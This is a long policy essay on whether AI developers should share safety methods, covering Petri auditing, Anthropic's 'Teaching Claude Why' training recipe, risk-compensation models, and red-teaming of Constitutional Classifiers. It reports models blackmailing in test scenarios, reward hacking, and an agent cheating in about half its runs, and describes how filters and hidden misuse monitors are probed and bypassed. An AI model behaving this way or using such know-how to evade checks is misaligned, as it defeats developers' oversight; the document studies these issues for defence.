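Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, deals more directly with alignment. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model holds a long conversation with the model under test, inventing the user's messages and tool results. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

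The tool also works with other companies' models. Anthropic ran it on ten models, using auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI and judge models from those two companies and Google. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used OpenAI models as target, auditor and judge, and ran 1,500 audits for each method of editing training data that it compared.

Publishing Petri, a test Anthropic developed, reveals almost nothing about how the company trains Claude. A rival might still suspect that the test favours Anthropic's models, so Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which has more than 170 built-in scenarios, as a collaboration with AISI's red team, the group that tries to make models misbehave.

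An add-on to the testing tool Petri makes tests more realistic by using a product's real system prompt and the software around the model. Outsiders often don't have these, so even when the tool is shared, a developer can probably run a more realistic test of its own model than anyone else can.

The other problem is that developers can train on a public test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas very similar to their blackmail test, it blackmailed less but did no better on a broader set of audits it hadn't been trained for. A developer could improve its Petri scores in the same way without making its model much safer. Evaluators can share the software but hold back some scenarios, as Gray Swan does with its cheating test.

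### What a rival would need to repeat "Teaching Claude Why"

Training recipes are harder to share without exposing proprietary details. "Teaching Claude Why" is unusually open for a paper about a commercial model, but a rival would still have to rebuild much of the recipe.

| Part | What Anthropic disclosed | What a rival would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour | Nothing |
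| Results | Rates of misbehaviour for many versions, including ones that barely worked | Measurements on its own models |
| Recipe | The main steps, many of the prompts, and which steps mattered most | Some missing prompts, and a way to fit the recipe into the rest of its training |
| Data | One full advice conversation, excerpts from others, and dataset sizes | About 3 million tokens of advice, and up to 300 million or more of documents and stories |
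| Training system | A general description | A starting model, a reward model, practice tasks and the right mixture of them |

The documents and stories belong to a second method in the same paper. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about its constitution, along with fiction about AI systems that behave well. To keep the documents varied, the researchers had Claude list about a hundred document types and split these into several thousand subtypes. Claude then drafted, rewrote and scored the documents. Training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

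A competent rival could produce the data. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, writing 300 million tokens once would cost $7,500. Discarded drafts and rewrites might multiply that several times, but even then the sum would be trivial for a frontier developer. Fitting the method into a full training run is probably more expensive, because the rival has to find out how much of each dataset to use and whether later stages undo the effect.

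Anthropic also disclosed facts about its past training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all its data on avoiding harm consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, and the researchers think this gap largely explains the blackmail. A rival can check its own data for the same gap without copying anything else. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. These disclosures probably did Anthropic little harm, since it had already changed its methods.

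Outsiders have reused parts of the recipe without the original data. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) adapted the steps for writing advice conversations, added stories about a generic AI character, and filtered out texts that mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The researchers could start from Claude's constitution because Anthropic had published it. OpenAI staff welcomed this. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi quotes one of them, Boaz Barak, as saying that ways of shaping AI systems are "best evolved through sharing and public discussions".

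de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a miniature version of the idea. They trained a small model from Alibaba to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10% of those answers after training on examples alone, and 94% when each example also stated the rule. However, an irrelevant sentence in place of the rule still produced 62%, which they couldn't explain. The idea is therefore easy to reproduce on a small scale, but the reason it works is less clear than the paper's title suggests.

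### Distillation

One reason to guard data is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, even if its developer never sees the stronger model's weights or original training data. Companies do this openly with their own models. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples produced with its R1 model to improve smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta.

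A rival can train its own model on another developer's transcripts without permission. Long transcripts that include the model's written reasoning are the most useful for this, because the rival's model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the answer. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024. Safety researchers want the same transcripts because a model's reasoning may show why it misbehaved. A developer can publish a few excerpts to give researchers some evidence without giving rivals a training set.

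A reward model carries a similar risk. A rival that obtained one could use it to score its own model's answers, and so benefit from the judgements that went into building it without collecting any itself.

The commercial risk of sharing training data depends on the dataset. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of ethical advice are a poor target for distillation because the set is small, covers a narrow subject, and was generated with the model's extended reasoning turned off. The method for producing similar data is also already public. Anthropic could probably release this dataset with little commercial harm, but large collections of transcripts from coding or research agents would be far more valuable to a competitor.

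Borrowed data can also harm the model that trains on it. De la Fuente and Conmy taught a small Alibaba model two traits, concern for animals and a desire to keep running, using explanations written either by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or by the small model itself. GPT-4.1's explanations instilled the traits more strongly but lowered the model's scores more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In a separate experiment on a larger Alibaba model, mixing the borrowed data with the model's own answers to unrelated requests prevented most of the damage. A rival may therefore do better to use Anthropic's recipe but have its own model write the data.

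### Intermediaries

A developer that doesn't want rivals to see its work could show it to a trusted third party. This suits incident reports. Several developers could send a nonprofit detailed accounts of their failures, and its staff would look for common causes and publish the lessons without naming the companies. Anonymity is hard to protect, though, when only a few companies train frontier models and each has recognisable products.

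Intermediaries also suit evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that a secure computing environment can keep test data private during an evaluation. An outsider could then test a developer's model without handing over questions that the developer might train on.

An intermediary is less useful for training recipes. It can try a recipe on an open model but not on a rival's closed one. Its staff would have to be able to judge frontier training methods, and developers would want to hire such people. Holding every company's secrets would also make it an attractive target for thieves.

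### Delayed release

Anthropic has applied the methods in "Teaching Claude Why" to every commercial Claude model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It published the paper in May 2026, after using the methods for about six months. The delay may not have been deliberate, but it was as long as Google DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers.

Publishing a technique after a delay lets its developer keep some of the reward for inventing it, but rivals have to do without it in the meantime. A method can also become partly outdated in six months. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments behind their advice dataset, and they expect that newer models could combine some of the steps.

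A company can reasonably delay publishing a training recipe that gives it a commercial advantage, preferably until a date it announces in advance. Delay is much harder to justify for a warning about an attack or a dangerous failure, because other developers need the warning while they can still act on it.

### Demonstrations on open-weight models

A developer can also demonstrate a method on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It can then publish the data, the code and the trained model without revealing how it builds its own products.

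So far, outsiders have done much of this work, and they have had to guess at what companies do. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested methods like Anthropic's, which use documents and stories, on open models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model chose ships for trading runs and could either follow a charter or maximise profit. They first trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

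Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit cut the figure to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later training.

These findings may be compatible, since Anthropic's later training was meant to make the model harmless and didn't conflict with the constitution. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's documents are better. Baines and colleagues accept that their methods may not match current practice at frontier companies, and say more openness would help settle the question.

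Jose and Stastny (2026) report another limit in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to keep it from becoming misaligned in other ways if it later learned to cheat. The model endorsed the idea when asked, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Inoculation prompting did prevent the wider misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues had already said that they didn't expect their methods to reduce the risk of reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

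A developer that tests only a small open model might also wrongly conclude that a useful method doesn't work. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to the documents at any dose they gave it, although larger models did.

Developers could remove much of the guesswork by running these demonstrations themselves. Anthropic could apply its actual recipe to a large open-weight model, publish everything it used, and report how the results compare with those on Claude. If the trained model failed the ship-dispatching test too, researchers would know the weakness doesn't come from details Anthropic left out.

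## Do shared safety methods also advance capabilities or invite more risk?

Publishing a safety method could make AI more dangerous even if it doesn't reveal how the developer trains its models. The method might make rivals' models more capable as well as safer, a by-product known as a *capability externality*. Or it might lead developers to race harder because racing has become less dangerous, an example of what economists call *risk compensation*.

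A developer can check whether a safety method also advances capabilities by training the same model with and without it. Risk compensation, where developers take more risks because a method makes them feel safer, depends on what rivals do next, so a developer can't test for it this way in advance. Most of the work on risk compensation in AI consists of mathematical models.

### How learning from human feedback helped to sell chatbots

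The usual example of a capability externality is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The original model practises on many requests, and training reinforces the answers that score well.

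If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the usual reward model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)).

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person would prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Once trained, the reward model can grade far more answers than people could read. Developers usually penalise the model being trained for drifting far from its starting point, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

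Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of the method in 2017. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw the method as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He had considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

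Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proved commercially valuable. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages continue that way. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on demonstrations and human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

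### Did the research do more harm than good?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build simple solutions before they can study how those fail, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, use many of the same techniques. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. In his view, avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, which might have made later progress more abrupt. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

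Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and that this was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement from RLHF was modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could try, and to how few people had noticed how good the underlying models had become.

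Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users. He thought its developers had used the next best technique instead of RLHF and had ended up with a product that wasn't economically viable. If he was right, the example would be good evidence for his view, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how the chatbot was trained.

Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be a 2–5% increase, an estimate Christiano probably accepted. Christiano estimated that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka expected a larger effect because much of the new money would go directly towards building it.

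Their argument was about whether to do the research at all, and the case against publishing it is weaker. ChatGPT would have attracted customers and investors even if OpenAI had kept its training method secret. Publishing the method made it easier for rivals to build similar chatbots, but they would have had a strong reason to look for it once they saw the product. Publication also gave safety researchers a method to improve on, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI.

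### The argument over interpretability research

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether publishing interpretability findings could speed up AI development. Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. A university team used a test based on this behaviour to identify what a rival type of model lacked, and designed a new component, H3, to supply it. A small model that combined H3 with standard components predicted text better than a standard model of the same size.

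Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, supported interpretability research but argued that it shouldn't all stay public indefinitely. He wanted researchers to keep their findings private if they came to understand models well enough to advance capabilities significantly. The case for publishing was that outsiders can check and extend only what they can read, and that developers need to understand models to notice when one is deceiving them. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out arguments on both sides that April.

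H3 shows that an interpretability result can help someone design a more capable model. It is weaker evidence that secrecy would have prevented this, because memory tests of this kind are older than Anthropic's work and the team might have designed H3 without it. Soares's proposal is also hard to apply because researchers often can't tell which explanation of a model will later suggest a better design.

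### Which safety problems go away as models improve?

Single cases can't show how often safety and capability rise together. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared safety benchmarks with general ability across up to 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, using the single dimension on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and −100% would mean reversed rankings.

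| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising ordinary moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
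| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better safety scores and present ordinary capability gains as safety work. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing".

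A high correlation doesn't show that a safety method makes models more capable. A method that corrects common misconceptions might improve a model's TruthfulQA score and nothing else. The correlations are more useful for deciding which methods are worth sharing. Problems that shrink as models improve may partly go away on their own. Flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks did not shrink, so developers need one another's methods more for those.

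The figures describe models from 2024, but later studies mostly found that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model behave well. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty, which means saying what the model believes, from accuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

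Even among safety benchmarks, scores can rise with capability on one and fall on another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models. More capable models were better at telling safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents (correlation 0.71), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). As in the earlier contrast between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, more capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing but not necessarily at refraining from it.

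Small samples of models can mislead, though. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, also reports that tests with the same safety label often rank models differently. A developer that wants to know whether its method improves safety more than capability should therefore use several tests of each.

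### How a safety method can increase risk

Risk compensation can occur even when a method doesn't affect capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model early or test it for longer. Early release earns an extra 10, and a disaster would cost the developer 100. The chance of disaster is 15% with early release and 3% with more testing. Releasing early would raise the developer's expected losses by 12 to gain 10, so it chooses more testing.

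Now a rival publishes a method that halves both risks, to 7.5% for early release and 1.5% for later release. Releasing early now adds 6 to expected losses, less than the 10 it earns, so the developer releases early. The chance of disaster rises from 3% to 7.5%. The developer is better off on average, but anyone else a disaster would harm is worse off.

The table also shows a more reckless developer, which earns 20 from early release and would therefore skip the testing anyway.

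| Reduction in both risks | Cautious developer's choice | Its chance of disaster | Reckless developer's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More testing | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | More testing | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| 50% | Early release | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 90% | Early release | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Any reduction between about 17% and 80% makes the cautious developer more dangerous. The reckless developer has no caution to give up, so any reduction makes it safer.

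*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) found a similar pattern in a model of a race between two states developing a risky technology. Each state learns more over time and decides whether to wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

In one example, one state is ahead of the other, and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up, and then use a weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that lowers the risk per deployment from just above 20% to just below 17% can therefore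 make a disaster more likely overall.

Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements only help. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they need less encouragement to deploy a dangerous version. Sharing a modest safety improvement is therefore, perhaps surprisingly, riskier among cautious competitors than among reckless ones.

### Sharing safety methods and sharing capabilities

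In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) thought that openness about safety measures was plausibly good, but worried about openness in science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers can stay close to the leader in a race. The leader may then lose its place to a less careful rival if it spends six months finishing its safety work or adopts a safety measure that makes its system much slower.

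A safety method with a large capability externality could have the effects that worried Bostrom. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is about the price of computing power, but it offers a way to think about this problem. In its model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning the race but can also make safety harder to achieve. The extra resources needed to make a powerful system safe are sometimes called the *safety tax*.

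In the model, a developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^−*θ*.

A developer devotes computing power *X*ₚ to performance and *X*ₛ to safety, and *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its computing power is, *α* and *β* measure how fast each output grows as computing power increases, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely when it is above.

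If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer uses four times as much computing power on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41% when *θ* = 0.5. When *θ* = 1.5, they fall by about 29%, because the more powerful system adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. A shared method that made every unit of computing power more productive for both purposes would have the same effect as a lower price for computing power, even if the method were labelled safety research.

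Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by making the race closer. This suggests that a capability-enhancing method may be safer if only one careful leader has it than if everyone does, though the model leaves out what the leader might do with its power. Alternatively, a leader could use its knowledge to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

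### Two models from late 2026

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about publishing capability research. In the model, three companies race through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each company chooses how much computing power to use for capability research, while its safety effort stays fixed. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

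In the main scenario, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a single rule gave all three companies the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The numbers are illustrative, and the 75% comes from another group's scenario, not from data.

If every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Speed would no longer help a company win the prize, because nobody could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take into account the full danger of going faster. Bostrom was considering a world where a rival can still overtake a developer that pauses. Real companies are probably closer to his case, since they keep some research private and publish the rest late, as Gan acknowledges.

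Gan notes that publishing safety findings has different effects but doesn't model them. In the paper's nearest case, each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If the companies kept spending half of their computing power on capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Risk compensation therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit. These companies are already racing hard, like the reckless developer in the example.

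Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate. The risk of disaster is zero while the more capable company is below the threshold, and grows with that company's distance above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

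When the risk above the threshold is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither company would gain by slowing down alone. In that case, companies that start level at the threshold can't sustain permanent joint restraint. When the risk is high, they can, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

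In the model, two kinds of safety improvement therefore have opposite effects. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10% a year when they advance at full speed, and going beyond the threshold carries a constant 3% annual risk of disaster. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, staying at the threshold lowers that growth by 5 percentage points, so they would earn more by racing together. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, staying at the threshold lowers growth by only 2 points, and they would do better to slow down together. But if a method then cut the risk beyond the threshold to 1% without moving the threshold, racing would again be more profitable.

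A method that lets developers build more capable systems safely acts like a faster-rising threshold in the models. One that only makes an unsafe system somewhat less likely to cause a disaster acts like a lower risk beyond that threshold, and is more likely to encourage racing. Most real techniques probably do some of both. The models also leave out much that matters, including developers' concern for people outside the company, so they are more useful for understanding how sharing could backfire than for estimating how often it would.

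### What withholding a method costs

Rivals can still release their models when a developer keeps a safety method private. In the earlier example, the reckless developer has a 15% chance of causing a disaster without the method and a 7.5% chance with it. If its rivals withhold the method to avoid encouraging risk-taking, its risk stays at 15%. Withholding helps only if some developers are holding back because of the danger the method would reduce.

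In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs, and xAI released it anyway. Since fear of cheating evidently isn't keeping such models off the market, publishing a method for preventing it would probably do more good than harm. This might not hold if developers were refusing to give their agents some dangerous power because they couldn't control the agents. A partial solution might then persuade developers to take the risk, so its inventor would have reason to wait to publish until the method worked much better.

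The size of the improvement therefore matters as well as its direction. A developer should measure how much the method reduces failures under realistic conditions, including on models it wasn't designed for, because rivals that overestimate the method may drop other precautions. The developer should also compare models' general ability with and without the method, using the same amount of training compute. A small gain in ability is a weak reason for secrecy if the method prevents serious failures, but a large gain with little safety benefit means the developer is mostly sharing capability research.

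The decision also depends on how soon rivals would find the method themselves. If they are a month away, withholding it prevents little extra racing or harm. If they are years away, withholding it could prevent a lot of both, and it matters much more whether rivals would use the method to improve the safety of models they already plan to release or to release models they would otherwise have held back.

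## Does publishing misuse safeguards help attackers?

Misuse safeguards, unlike alignment techniques, face outside attackers, who can read whatever a developer publishes about the safeguards. Security specialists were debating this kind of risk long before AI, and some of their conclusions apply to AI safeguards too.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military codes. One was that a system must stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Only the key, the word or number that unlocks a message, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

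Hiding a design can still help a little. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that flaws may be harder to find when an attacker must first work out how a system operates. They object to relying on secrecy because it gives the owner a false sense of security and stops outsiders from pointing out mistakes.

Kerckhoffs's principle works for codes because keys are random, easy to replace and very hard to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer trying a trillion per second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to try them all, and an attacker can't learn from a wrong guess how close it was.

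An AI safeguard has no exact equivalent of a secret key. Many safeguards are filters, which are themselves trained models, and the closest thing to a key is the filter's weights together with the score at which it blocks a request. A developer can keep these secret and change them, but a replacement trained on similar examples will probably make similar mistakes. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the weights, only to find something the filter misjudges. Testers of one of the strongest published filters found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is a good result for a filter, but a key that could be found in that many attempts would be very insecure.

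### When secrecy works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asks how far Kerckhoffs's principle extends beyond codes. He starts from two slogans that seem to conflict. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire argues that either can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

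| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: software that many people inspect and repair |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning that several organisations need |

How much attackers gain depends on how often they can attack, how much they learn each time, and whether they share it. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it. The camera keeps working because trespassers don't find out where it is.

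Secrecy about a filter that blocks requests loses much of its value over time, because attackers can learn to get past the filter by trial and error. Trying a request takes almost no effort, attackers can see from a refusal that it failed, and people can post their successes online. A developer can slow this down by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, which makes each attempt harder.

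*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic silently monitors for misuse by having Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper describes the method and these results but gives the wording of the instruction only "for illustration". This is sensible because if users never see the assessment, they can't work out the wording by trial and error, so it can stay secret for much longer than a blocking filter's behaviour.

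Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when no one can warn them without also reaching attackers, and when no one can order them to install a fix. Frontier AI doesn't fit this description well. A few companies run the most capable models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities privately, so they can warn one another without telling everyone. Public disclosure matters more to small developers and people who run open-weight models, because no one has a complete list of them.

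The model can be difficult to apply because it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn, as Swire agreed in a reply to the security specialist Adam Shostack. Barry Fitzgerald raised a different objection in the mailing-list exchange *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), pointing out that open-source advocates want disclosure of programs that people receive but accept that a company may keep its internal modifications secret. By that standard, a developer should disclose the safeguards in an AI model it gives away, but not necessarily a filter that runs on its own servers.

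### Weaknesses that nobody can simply patch

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns AI researchers against borrowing publication rules from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security, for example that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it.

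Those arguments make sense for software because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher disclosed a flaw in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems by hand. Criminals can also use AI to exploit social habits. Some have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is possible.

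Most of their examples are technologies that someone could misuse, not defences. But they warn that knowledge of a defence can help people evade it, and give this as a reason not to release detection systems freely.

Their framework is more favourable to publishing safeguards when one company can impose a fix centrally. A developer that improves a filter on its own servers protects every user of the model at once. For example, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, a bypass that had prompted the United States to impose export controls. The framework is less favourable to publishing safeguards for open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

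Even when a model runs on its developer's own servers, fixing one vulnerability is easier than removing the cause of new ones. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask some of the same questions, so a filter that blocks more poisoners will usually block more students too.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help people most when they can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A well-funded intelligence service may not need a paper about a filter, and a casual troublemaker may not understand it, so the extra danger comes mainly from attackers in between. Defenders likewise vary in skill. OpenAI could probably design a good filter without Anthropic's help, but a smaller company might need a paper to follow.

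### Anthropic's published filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers first write a "constitution", here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model then generates requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate and reword them to add variety. The researchers train one filter on the requests and another on the answers. The second filter reassesses each answer as Claude writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

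To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal bypass, one approach that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. It offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. It was also expensive to run, according to Anthropic's announcement blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

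An improved version refused far less, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reduced the computation required. In that system, a probe first checks every conversation using a very small calculation on Claude's internal activity. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, which reads each answer together with the request.

| | Prototype, 2025 | Improved version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
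|---|---|---|---|
| Test | About 4,720 hours by people | Automated attempts | 1,736 hours by people |
| Result | No universal bypass | Over 95% of attempts blocked, compared with 14% without the filters | One serious hole in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

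The results rows aren't directly comparable because the tests used different questions and different attackers. "Serious" in the last column means an approach answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic reports that a bounty programme found one universal bypass of the first-generation filters. Outside experts also found universal bypasses of an intermediate version of the successor, though Anthropic's paid testers had not. Defences published with good scores have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

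Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal bypass as the goal, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues give a calculation that partly answers this. They suppose that someone completes each step of a scientific process 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

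0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The filters lower the chance of completing a ten-step process from about 60% to about 7%. They lower the chance of completing a single step only from 95% to 77%, so Willison's objection is stronger for short tasks. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a person who fails does not ask again.

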